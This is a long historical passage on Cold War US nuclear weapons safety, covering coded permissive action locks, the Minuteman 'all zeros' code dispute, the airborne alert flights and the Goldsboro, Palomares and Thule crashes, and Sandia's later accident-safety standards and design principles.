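| V | Option IV, plus American forces' weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option, which took the longest but did not single out the allies as untrustworthy. Stevens puts the extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission at $23 million. In March 1963 the White House gave the work the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

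Wiesner accepted unfinished technology because the program was urgent. Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Bombs that were hard to modify would get a combination lock over a socket, and would not work without an arming plug in that socket. Crews would keep these plugs, and those for artillery shells and short-range missiles, in safes that could destroy their contents. Nobody had a suitable lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

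The order did not apply to bombers and missiles in the United States, so for several years a small bomb in Germany was better protected by coded locks than a much larger one in Nebraska.

### How the locks improved

Published accounts describe permissive action links only in outline. The simplest were three-digit combination locks. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the number. The first electromechanical type, Category A, went on missiles. Before launch, a crew plugged a portable controller into the weapon and entered a code, usually described as four digits. Category B, for bombs, needed fewer wires, which let a pilot unlock the weapon from the cockpit. Later models let crews check the code, change it or relock the weapon.

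A four-digit lock has only 10,000 combinations, so someone trying one every five seconds would get through them all in about fourteen hours. Designers therefore limited the number of attempts. If a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in 1,000 of opening it. With the six-digit codes used in later types, the chance would be one in 100,000. Category D locks accept several codes for different purposes, so headquarters can unlock one group of weapons with a single message, run a training exercise or disable a weapon. Category F locks take twelve digits.

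A code switch doesn't help if a thief can learn the code or bypass the lock. The original switch was noisy, and Sandia's engineers worried that its sounds might reveal the code. They sent a prototype to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service, whose staff tried for about two weeks to pick it and failed. John Kane, a technician in the same Sandia division as the inventor, was not convinced, and after some imaginative experiments he found a way to pick it. People at Sandia called this kind of work "blackhatting," and the laboratory soon formed a separate division to attack its own designs. It also hired outside contractors because it feared that its specialists thought too much alike. Stevens, however, concluded from Kane's success that close knowledge of the technology might matter more than independence.

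The attackers could not test the locks against a specification, as engineers normally test a component, because nobody had defined which intruders a lock must defeat or what it should do to them.

Bypassing the lock was the more serious threat. On early weapons an expert might have wired around it fairly easily, so designers put later versions deep inside the warhead. They also worked on weapons that would disable themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock or entered too many wrong codes. Sandia had essentially finished developing this protection by mid-1965, but no customer had asked for it, and the laboratory disbanded the team. Self-disabling protection reached the stockpile later, in weapons with Category D and F locks. Once triggered, it leaves the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it.

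### What the officers feared

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The danger of not having the codes was greatest in Europe, where Soviet forces would probably attack headquarters and communications at the start of a war.

Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American custodian with the unit, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without the lock. A headquarters that could transmit an order to fire could also transmit a code. This was a good answer to the fear of delay, but once a unit received the code in a crisis, the lock would no longer restrain the people who held both the code and the weapon. Wiesner himself had listed high tension and combat among the times when control mattered most.

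He also wrote that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable, but in Europe the batteries and chargers that supported the locks began to fail. Gene Ives and Ken Flynn of Sandia went there to help the troops fix the problems, and reported what they learned to the designers. Some officers thought that civilians had put their missions at risk by forcing unreliable hardware on them. Stevens met people who still resented it long afterwards. The officers were right about the batteries, but engineers could correct that fault without giving up the codes.

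Sandia's practice partly supports the Joint Chiefs. The laboratory used separate hardware and separate design teams for accident protection and coded locks, because the two have to release at different times. A safety switch should block current until as late as possible in an attack, while a coded lock should release as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch doing both jobs would either delay the crew or remove the protection against accidents too early.

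But the Joint Chiefs' argument left out how locks might change what civilian leaders would permit. A president could let commanders disperse locked weapons in a crisis, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without giving those commanders the power to use them. Many officers eventually accepted the locks for this reason.

### The slow spread to strategic forces

Even in Europe the program took far longer than Wiesner had forecast. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no coded lock. The services needed about two more years to equip them all. As late as 1981, roughly half the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks.

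Strategic forces mostly relied instead on a coded switch in the aircraft or launch system that keeps the crew from releasing or launching the weapon. Officials were discussing such a lock for Minuteman by August 1963. Strategic bombers and missiles had working code systems by about 1977, partly because officials took the danger from their own crews more seriously than before.

The Navy resisted coded locks the longest. It argued that nobody could easily seize a submarine at sea, that no foreign personnel had custody of its missiles, and that a submerged crew might not receive a code. It relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of many people on board. Those procedures make it very hard for one person to launch a missile, but they don't stop a crew whose officers wrongly agree that they have an order. The Navy added a coded control to its missile submarines in the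 1990s, after an official fail-safe review.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known dispute about these locks concerns the Minuteman missile. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later became a prominent critic of nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, about the locks McNamara had ordered for the missiles. McNamara considered them essential. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but quietly set every combination to zeros, and that every crew knew this. By Blair's account, McNamara was outraged and demanded to know who had authorized it.

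After the story spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force for an explanation. The Air Force replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. The technical manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and states that they will normally be at 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch 45 degrees, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 checklist, by contrast, instructs the crew to dial in an unlock code first.

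According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and planned to let one officer sleep during a shift, which would weaken the two-man rule. To compensate, it removed the launch enable code from the control centers and fitted a new panel that needed a code from headquarters, which would send it only with a valid launch order. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules.

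The Air Force's denial may be true in a narrow sense. The 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that the switch makes available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been only a dial setting, and the missile may have recognized another number stored in the equipment. But this would not support the larger claim that crews depended on a code from higher authority. If the command had to remove the code from the control centers in 1977, the crews had it until then. The two-man rule remained, and the crew of a second control center normally had to turn their keys too, but these safeguards worked only if other crew members refused to cooperate.

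Blair's account of the motive has less support. The manuals confirm how the panel worked, and the history confirms that crews could launch without a code from outside. Neither shows that Strategic Air Command chose zeros to defeat McNamara's policy. Officers may simply have wanted to ensure that a missing code could not stop a launch.

### Missiles close to launch

A lock in a warhead prevents a nuclear explosion, but it does not necessarily prevent the missile's launch, and an enemy who saw the missile rise could not know that its warhead was locked. Stevens notes that safety reviewers in the 1960s and 1970s still tended to treat an unauthorized launch as less of a concern for the weapons laboratories when the warhead had a coded lock.

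Minuteman had a launch problem of this kind from its first year. Its 1962 manual, which Blair quotes, described an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch had been met, so one more fault or error might start a countdown. Crews could prevent a countdown for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. Blair writes that when security teams feared a launch, they sometimes parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew sideways.

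Two decades later the Army planned something riskier for Pershing II, a missile it was about to deploy in West Germany. Its analysts had found that human errors in the countdown caused many of the failures in exercises with the earlier Pershing, so they wanted crews to practice the whole countdown, stopping one second before launch, on missiles with real warheads and rocket igniters installed. Crews would remove the pins that held the missile to its launcher and turn the launch key, using simulated codes, with only the lock in the warhead still closed.

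Stevens, the technical adviser to the safety review, thought the idea was so absurd that someone was sure to reject it earlier. When nobody did, he drafted a statement that the practice lacked adequate safeguards and that the Army should drop it. The reviewers voted the statement down five to two, and it went forward as a minority opinion. The Army's reasoning was sound about reliability, because crews who have practiced every step make fewer mistakes. But the crews could have practiced those steps on missiles without igniters and still received nearly the same training.

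### Authority given in advance

Coded locks require someone with authority to survive and send the code, and presidents were not sure that anyone would. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes declassified American studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy the means of sending their orders.

President Eisenhower had dealt with this danger in the late 1950s by approving secret instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if they could not reach the president in time. Later presidents also gave senior officers conditional authority to launch.

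The arrangement had a clear military purpose. If an enemy knows that killing one person will prevent retaliation, that person becomes a tempting target. But delegation also means that a commander who wrongly concludes that Washington has been destroyed can start a war while obeying his instructions. Such an attack would not count as unauthorized use, and a coded lock could prevent it only if the commander had to get the code from someone else. That requirement might make the delegation fail in the emergency for which Eisenhower intended it.

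The character of the people who held this power therefore mattered a great deal. One general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable.

### How other countries control their weapons

Britain has placed the most trust in its officers. Its missile submarines carry no lock that needs a code from shore, and each has a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Only one submarine is on patrol at a time, so British governments have had more reason to fear that an order will not arrive than that a crew will act without one. Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a simple cylindrical key until the service retired the last of them in 1998.

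In April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle, French scientists had a nuclear device at a test site in the Sahara. The government ordered them to detonate it, and some accounts say this was to keep it from the rebels. France now has a formal system of government control over its weapons, which is meant to ensure that the president's order gets through and that nobody can fire without it. The technical details are secret.

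Soviet leaders were more worried about disobedience, and kept warheads under special custodians and away from many of the units that would fire them. Later, missile crews could not launch without codes held by the General Staff. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a backup system to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had destroyed the leadership, and Russia has kept it. Like Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter reduces the danger of a surprise attack on the leadership, but creates another way for weapons to be launched without an order from a living leader.

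A military body called the Strategic Plans Division looks after Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistani officials have said that their weapons have coded locks, that more than one person must take part in any use, and that the division screens its staff. No outsider has been able to verify the design of the locks or who holds the codes. Short-range missiles for use against an Indian invasion are harder to control, because Pakistan may have to move them close to the border, and perhaps release their codes, before the fighting starts.

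## 1958 to 1968: armed bombers in the air and the crashes that ended the flights

### Bombers out of reach

While Sandia was fitting coded locks to small bombs in Europe, Strategic Air Command was flying much larger bombs around the clock without such locks. Burr (2010), a historian at the National Security Archive, cites Don Clawson, an Air Force pilot who later marveled at how completely the country had relied on the integrity of its B-52 crews. Clawson wrote that, despite what films suggested, the aircraft had no electronic lock to prevent a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

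Airborne alert kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, where an attack on their bases could not destroy them. According to Strategic Air Command's official history of alert operations (1991), planners in the mid-1950s expected the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, to rely on surprise. From October 1957 the command kept loaded bombers on the ground with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. Its commander, General Thomas Power, wanted airborne alert as further protection once Soviet ballistic missiles could strike the bases. He also thought the flights would strengthen American diplomacy, especially in a crisis, when the command could expand them.

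Burr points out that airborne alert also suited a preemptive attack, because the bombers would already be part of the way to their targets. A Soviet leader might therefore take them for the start of an attack, which complicates Schelling's case that airborne bombers make leaders calmer. According to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*, Canadian officials worried in 1959 that nuclear-armed flights over their country might trigger a war.

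The first test, Head Start, ran from September to December 1958 at Loring Air Force Base in Maine. B-52s flew over Canada and Greenland, refueled in the air and listened for coded radio messages from headquarters. A crew would leave its orbit for Soviet territory only if it received the one kind of message that committed it to combat, so a crew with a broken radio would not attack. The Air Force called this system positive control.

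Head Start was also the first exercise with high-yield sealed-pit weapons. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to confine it to Loring, so that a crash on takeoff or landing could scatter radioactive material at only one base. One B-52 had caught fire at Loring in June, and another had crashed near the base in early September. President Eisenhower did not let the bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October.

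By 1961 the command had flown more than 6,000 of these sorties, and that year it began a permanent program code-named Chrome Dome. Kristensen (2004), in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, describes up to twelve bombers in the air at once on three main routes: over Greenland, across Spain into the Mediterranean, and from Alaska toward Japan. Each bomber usually carried four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones.

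A flight lasted about 24 hours. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Hard Day's Night*, a navigator describes his mission of January 5, 1966, which was part of a 27-hour workday that immediately followed five days on ground alert. Twelve flights a day add up to about 4,400 a year. If only one in 10,000 had crashed, the command would have lost a loaded bomber about every two years and three months.

### What the flights added to deterrence

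The command's own tables show how quickly missiles overtook the airborne bombers. The figures are for December 31 of each year.

| Year | B-52s on airborne alert | All bombers on alert | Intercontinental missiles on alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 11 | 327 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 519 | 26 |
| 1963 | 11 | 551 | 426 |
| 1965 | 12 | 314 | 829 |
| 1966 | 3 | 301 | 887 |
| 1967 | 4 | 223 | 955 |
| 1968 | 0 | 166 | 978 |

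In 1959 the eleven B-52s in the air were the only part of the command's force sure to survive a surprise attack on its bases. The first missiles did little to change this, because many stood in launchers above ground. By 1965 the command had more than 800 missiles on alert, most in hardened silos, and the twelve airborne bombers made up about one percent of its alert force. Bombers were arguably still insurance against a hidden fault in the missiles, like the one that had disabled warheads on the Navy's submarines, but the hundreds on ground alert provided much of that insurance without the daily flights.

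Airborne alert probably mattered most as a display. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the command flew as many as 75 armed missions a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that about 20 percent of the command's planes had been aloft around the clock. Even if all 75 bombers were in the air at once, they were less than 5 percent of the command's bombers, so the flights impressed him more than their numbers justified.

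### Goldsboro, January 1961

On January 18, 1961, the Strategic Air Command was allowed to announce the flights if it called them "airborne indoctrination training." Six days later, a B-52 carrying two 4-megaton Mark 39 bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation "negligible," partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate before a sealed-pit weapon could detonate. If each mechanism is accidentally triggered in one accident out of 100, independently of the others, all four are triggered in only one accident out of 100 million. But a disintegrating aircraft can trigger several mechanisms at once, and if it triggers three, the chance of a detonation rises to one in 100.

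Something like this happened at Goldsboro. In a normal attack, the crew turned an arm/safe switch to "arm" from the cockpit. When the bomb left the aircraft, cords called lanyards pulled out safing pins, which freed a generator to supply the bomb with electric power. A parachute then opened, and a timer activated the high-voltage battery. Sandia engineers worked out in two reports that February how far each bomb had gone through this sequence:

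| Step | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins came out | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opened | Yes | No |
| Timer activated the high-voltage battery | Yes | No |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | At "safe" during the fall; the impact turned its indicator to "armed" but damaged the contacts |

The first bomb landed almost intact. The breakup of the aircraft had pulled the lanyards just as a deliberate release would have, and the bomb went through its normal sequence until the arm/safe switch blocked it. General Power had proposed removing the lanyards two years earlier because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. A program to remove them was already under way when the bomber crashed, and the Sandia analysts urged the Air Force to finish it quickly.

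Experts have agreed that the switch was important but have drawn different lessons from it. The engineers who wrote the 1961 reports thought it had worked as intended. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety director who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that this one switch was all that "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe." Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense that January, later said that a nuclear explosion was averted only because two wires did not cross. His description is misleading, because engineers had designed the switch to prevent such an explosion.

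The second bomb showed that a violent enough shock could turn the switch without any action by the crew. The bomb was not close to detonating, because its battery never activated and the switch needed undamaged contacts. The shock was that violent only because the parachute had failed, and that failure also kept the battery from activating. A bomb under an open parachute was therefore unlikely to arm itself by hitting the ground.

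Stray current from the aircraft was a more plausible threat to the first bomb, because it could have moved the switch before the bomb fell clear. How close the bomb came to exploding depends on how often that would happen when an aircraft broke up, which nobody knew. The Archive notes that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. Only one switch, of uncertain reliability, therefore prevented a multimegaton explosion, and the bomb came much closer to exploding than the Joint Chiefs' assurances implied.

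The flights continued after Goldsboro, and Chrome Dome began later the same year. Yet according to the command's official history, alert operations ran "without incident" until 1966.

### Palomares, January 1966

On the morning of January 17, 1966, a B-52 with four Mark 28 bombs met a tanker at 31,000 feet off southern Spain for its second refueling of the mission, as This Day in Aviation recounts. The two aircraft collided, killing seven of the eleven men aboard. Three of the bombs fell on land near the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

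At Palomares, the conventional explosive in two of the bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. In 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned that such an accident could spread plutonium well beyond the area of the blast and that the government might have to evacuate people and clean up the land. American crews removed 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from Palomares and shipped it to the United States.

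The fourth bomb stayed on the seabed for nearly three months. Press officers could not admit what the Navy was looking for because the government refused to confirm or deny where it kept nuclear weapons abroad. *Nuclear Weapons Accidents "Simply a Fact of Life"* (2013), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, reports that they eventually acknowledged that searchers had not yet found "the thing that is not a bomb."

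Some of the airmen who did the cleanup later blamed their illnesses on plutonium. These claims are hard to settle, because a cancer caused by plutonium looks like any other cancer and investigators have to reconstruct each man's exposure from poor records. The Air Force was still reviewing those exposures in 2001. In 2022 Congress let veterans of the Palomares and Thule cleanups who had certain cancers claim compensation without proving that radiation was the cause.

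The government of Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, then told the United States that resuming nuclear-armed flights over Spanish territory was "out of the question" for the foreseeable future. This refusal closed the direct route to the Mediterranean.

### The bomber that watched the radar

One of the airborne bombers had a different task, which was to watch the large radar at Thule, in northwestern Greenland. The United States had built the radar to detect Soviet missiles on their way to North America. If it went silent, headquarters would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. The command therefore kept a B-52 circling above the base at all hours so that the crew could report whether the station was still there.

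The arrangement addressed a real weakness, because an observer in the air could clear up confusion like the false alarm of November 1961.

The bomber watching the Thule radar station carried four hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed onto the station, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the crew at the same moment. If one of its bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, the military's sensors for detecting such explosions would have reported it just as they would an enemy strike. A single accident would then have produced evidence that all pointed to an attack. Carlson's 1959 report for the laboratories had warned of this kind of mistake, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later used the Thule flights in his theory of accidents.

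The mission may still have lowered the overall risk of accidental war, since communications lines fail far more often than aircraft crash onto radar stations. But an unarmed aircraft could have watched the radar just as well, without the danger from the bombs.

### Thule, January 1968

On January 21, 1968, the heating system malfunctioned on the B-52 watching Thule. It set fire to foam cushions on board, according to the Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025). The crew tried to reach the base for an emergency landing but had to bail out, and one of the seven men died. The bomber crashed onto the sea ice about seven miles from the base. Domeneghetti writes in *When America lost a nuclear bomb in Greenland* that a small group of Inughuit hunters reached the crash site first.

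The conventional explosive in all four bombs detonated and spread plutonium across miles of ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The base and its radar were undamaged, and staff there could tell headquarters what had happened, so the crash did not cause the confusion that the mission had made possible.

The United States wanted to leave the wreckage in place, but Danish scientists insisted on removing all of it. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) recounts that American officials agreed, probably because they feared losing the base. The crews worked in darkness until mid-February, in temperatures as low as 75 degrees below zero and winds above 80 miles an hour. The ice would melt by summer and drop any remaining debris 800 feet to the seafloor, so they had to finish before then.

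Strategic Air Command's history says that the recovery team removed all four weapons and "all possible traces of radioactive material." But searchers never found a uranium-235 rod from the second stage of one of the bombs. The BBC later suggested that a whole bomb might be missing. Svend Aage Christensen, a Danish researcher, examined the documents and rejected this. An article in Unredacted calls his case convincing, and a retired Air Force weapons technician commented on the article that the crews had recovered parts from all four bombs.

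The crash was also politically awkward because Denmark, which governed Greenland, banned nuclear weapons from its territory and was less than 48 hours from a national election. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the plane had "diverted" to Thule in an emergency. This was true of the last minutes of the flight but omitted that armed bombers had been circling the base for years.

The United States had never asked Denmark for permission to fly nuclear weapons over Greenland, because it thought a 1951 defense agreement and a later understanding with the prime minister already allowed it. Danish officials knew that B-52s flew over Greenland and gradually realized what they carried, but they preferred not to raise the matter until the crash forced them to. The two governments then negotiated for four months, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes. The United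 States pushed to regain its right to fly and store nuclear weapons in Greenland, but had to accept a new agreement that required prior consultation for both. The affair was still sensitive enough in 1995 that the Danish government ordered a historical inquiry.

### The decision to stop

Senior civilians in the Defense Department had wanted to end airborne alert for several years before Thule. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and missiles today, budget restrictions had kept the flights from becoming fully operational until the Cuban crisis. The Joint Chiefs protected the program for a while. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, on the budget for 1963, that he saw no need for a further decision on airborne alert because the Pentagon already had authority to run a deficit to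 pay for it.

In 1966 McNamara proposed ending the flights, arguing that missiles and warning radars had made them unnecessary. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected. Missiles could not fully replace even a small operation, because crews who flew regularly could expand the flights quickly in a crisis, as they had in 1962. The two sides compromised on about four bombers a day, and the command kept one of them over Thule.

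The compromise lasted until the crash in Greenland. The next day, Strategic Air Command ordered the weapons off its airborne bombers. The bombers still flew some missions unarmed, and by late 1969 their route avoided Greenland.

According to the command's history, the two accidents helped to end the program but were "insufficient to end it" alone. It attributes the end more to rising costs and to missiles, which could survive an attack and had freed the bombers for other work, including the war in Vietnam. The command had defended the flights and so had reason to prefer this explanation, but the record partly supports it. The 1961 accident at Goldsboro came much closer to a nuclear explosion than either of the later two, and it happened in the United States. Yet the flights expanded afterwards because the country had few missiles to replace them.

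The most likely explanation for the end of the flights is that missiles made them expendable and the crashes gave civilians the chance to overcome military resistance. Missiles and cost do not explain the timing. The number of missiles on alert caught up with the number of bombers on ground alert in April 1964, but the command still had twelve B-52s in the air at the end of 1965. That number fell to three in 1966, the year of the Palomares crash. After the Thule crash, the weapons came off the planes within a day, too quickly for a budget review. By then the accidents had also angered two allies whose airspace the bombers used.

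The flights resumed briefly in October 1969, when President Nixon secretly sent nuclear-armed B-52s over northern Alaska for several days. Unredacted explains that he hoped to alarm the Soviet Union enough that it would help him negotiate an end to the war in Vietnam. The danger of a crash was no smaller than it had been a year earlier, but he was willing to accept it in return for a diplomatic advantage.

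### Fewer accidents

Serious accidents became much rarer after Thule. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 nuclear accidents involving the Air Force from 1950 to January 1968, or about one every nine months. The official list of 32 accidents, which covers all the services, has only two later entries, a submarine that sank in the Atlantic in 1968 and a missile that exploded in Arkansas in 1980.

The end of the flights can explain only part of this drop. Airborne alert began in 1958 and accounted for only a handful of the 25 accidents. Many of the others happened on the ground, on training flights or while crews were moving weapons between bases, and these activities were shrinking too. The command's bomber force fell from 1,735 at the end of 1960 to 655 at the end of 1968. It retired the last of its B-47s, which had made up two-thirds of the 1960 force, and in 1965 stopped rotating them through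 overseas bases. The Vietnam War then took bombers and crews away from nuclear alert, leaving only 100 bombers on alert at the end of 1969.

Missiles in silos could not crash as bombers did, but they could still have accidents. In December 1964, technicians checking the security system of a Minuteman in South Dakota repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse. This set off a small rocket at the top of the missile, and the nose cone, with a 1.2-megaton warhead inside, fell 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. The Air Force was ready to haul the warhead out, but a weapons laboratory official said to wait for experts who knew the design. Sandia's investigators later warned that a careless recovery might have left the warhead in a more dangerous state than the fall had.

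Better devices inside the weapons cannot explain the drop, because devices that prevent detonation do not keep bombers from crashing. The Thule crash led to stricter design standards, but they applied mainly to new weapons. The Mark 28, the type that burned on the ice at Thule, stayed on fueled bombers waiting beside American runways.

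## 1968 to 1973: numerical standards and a new way to design for accidents

### What "one in a million" meant

On March 14, 1968, less than two months after the crash at Thule, Carl Walske sent the Atomic Energy Commission new safety standards for nuclear weapons. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department dealt with the Commission. He had been discussing the standards with Sandia's engineers since 1967 because he thought the existing requirement was ambiguous.

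A typical requirement of the time limited the chance of a premature detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. Stevens explains, in an objection he credits to Walske, that the requirement did not specify whether this figure applied to one weapon, one type of weapon or the whole stockpile, or over what period. If it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100 that some weapon would detonate by accident, which no official could have accepted.

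Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident. With one or two accidents a year, the national risk would then be only one or two in a million a year. Weaver adds that some agencies also factored in the chance of the accident happening, which gave a smaller figure for the same weapon.

Walske's letter set separate limits for different circumstances:

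| Circumstances | Highest acceptable chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in 10^9 per warhead over its lifetime |
| Accident, before launch | 1 in 10^6 per warhead in each accident |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10^4 |

The limit for normal conditions is the strictest because every weapon spends years in them. Across 10,000 weapons, it allows a total risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, which Stevens thought was probably politically acceptable. For a weapon of 1 to 10 megatons in a stockpile of 1,000, the 1957 formula would have allowed a lifetime risk 500 times as high, although that risk also included accidents and human error. Walske also set a limit of one in a million for one-point safety.

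He defined a normal environment as one that a weapon must survive and still be reliable, and an abnormal environment as one in which nobody expects it to stay fully reliable. In abnormal environments, designers therefore had to solve only the "never" half of the always/never problem. A bomb in a burning aircraft does not have to work, so engineers can arrange for the fire to disable it.

The limits applied only to detonations caused by failing components when the weapon was receiving no signals except routine ones, such as those for monitoring, so they did not cover a crew arming a bomb by mistake, sabotage or the spread of plutonium. Walske also wrote that he expected no increase in the time or cost of developing weapons. That could be true only if existing designs already came close to the standard, and nobody knew whether they did.

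### Why the accident record could not prove it

By the late 1960s, 23 weapons had been in fires, and none had produced a nuclear explosion. If p is the chance of a nuclear explosion each time a weapon burns, the chance that all 23 escape is (1 − p)^23. Even if p were 3 percent, the odds of such a run would be about even. To find the highest value of p that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually ask when a run this good would happen only one time in 20:

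(1 − p)^23 = 0.05, so p = 0.12

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record could not rule out a 12 percent chance of a nuclear explosion each time a weapon burned, which is about 120,000 times Walske's limit.

This upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials without a failure. To demonstrate a bound of one in a million, engineers would need about three million weapons to burn without a nuclear explosion, which would take more than two million years at the rate of the previous eighteen years.

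Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every fire as a separate trial of the same weapon. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. Parts of all five weapons on board burned, according to the official account that Donnell reproduces. Because the weapons were in the same fire, they provide much less evidence than they would have in five separate fires.

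### A department with two years to succeed

People at Sandia were already arguing about safety when Walske wrote his letter. Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at the laboratory's California branch, had written a paper called *Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety*. He argued that safety was neglected, since far more staff assessed reliability than worked on safety. Managers recalled the copies and kept only one on file. Stevens thought the paper ignored Sandia's achievements and could have damaged the laboratory's influence, though he concedes that people might later describe the recall as suppression of dissent.

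Brumleve still had some success. Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, circulated a version of Brumleve's argument to selected reviewers. In February 1968 Howard convened what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, and that summer he put Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department. Stevens asked for about six technical staff and two years of funding. As he remembers it, he promised in return that the group would either find an approach that improved safety by orders of magnitude or disband. He assigned Stan Spray, an engineer who had designed electrical systems for bombs, to develop such an approach.

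One possibility was to calculate the risk from a weapon's design. The Defense Department's contractors did this with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They assigned a probability to each failure and often put the overall chance of the event at one in ten billion or less. Stevens did not believe these figures, because nobody had enough records of real failures to support them.

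His staff tried the calculation on an invented circuit with switches like those in early nuclear weapons. They described the circuit as the wiring of an electric stove, so that an outside contractor could work on it without a security classification, and called the project HOTPOINT. The first runs, on Sandia's fastest scientific computer, suggested that the circuit could fail in far more ways than anyone could examine.

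Stevens therefore wanted a design whose safety did not depend on probabilities. He imagined engineers placing the hardware on a table, stating how it would behave in an accident and inviting skeptics to prove them wrong. They would ask a narrower question, "Will the system behave in a fire in the way we have predicted beforehand?", instead of trying to work out everything a weapon might do in a fire.

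### Burned circuit boards

Designers had counted on accidents to disable weapons. According to Donnell, they assumed, for example, that heat would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Between 1969 and 1972, Spray's division and Sandia's materials specialists burned, baked and crushed components to test such assumptions.

They began with bare materials, such as the plastic coating on copper wire, and in 1971 moved on to circuit boards sealed in plastic. A circuit board normally insulates its metal tracks from one another, but when it gets hot enough it chars, and the char can conduct electricity. A sealed weapon contains little or no oxygen, so the plastic leaves carbon behind instead of burning away. By early 1972 the group had found that, within a certain range of temperatures and times, engineers should expect short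 circuits in every combination of board and coating the group had tested.

Solder was also unreliable. It melted, as designers had assumed, but could then flow back into place and reconnect the circuit. A circuit diagram was therefore a poor guide to where current would go in a fire. For example, charred plastic could carry current around a safety switch placed between a battery and the firing circuit.

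One test involved a weapon already in production, the W72 warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. Engineers sent a very high current through the ground circuit of one of its boards, and charring and splattered metal connected circuits that should have been separate. Sandia's managers at once urged the government to halt production and recall the five or so warheads already delivered. Engineers then added fuses to block such currents. Fixing or retiring the thousands of older bombs took nearly two decades of argument.

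Spray's group displayed its damaged parts in what Weaver calls a "burned board room," where Sandia's managers and visiting defense officials could see them. The parts showed that some of the reasons engineers had given for calling a nuclear explosion in a crash unlikely were wrong, although nobody could work out from a charred board how likely an explosion was in a particular crash.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

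Spray's division had the outline of a new design by mid-1969, and Sandia published it internally the following spring. The design became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS.

Its first principle, isolation, means keeping energy away from the parts the weapon needs to detonate, such as the detonators and the equipment that fires them. Designers put these parts inside an exclusion region, a space surrounded by a strong conducting barrier. The barrier works as a Faraday cage, so current from lightning or a broken cable flows around the outside. As long as the barrier stays whole, engineers do not need to predict what charred wiring elsewhere in the weapon will do. Arming energy still needs a path in, which a mechanical switch called a strong link blocks until the crew arms the weapon.

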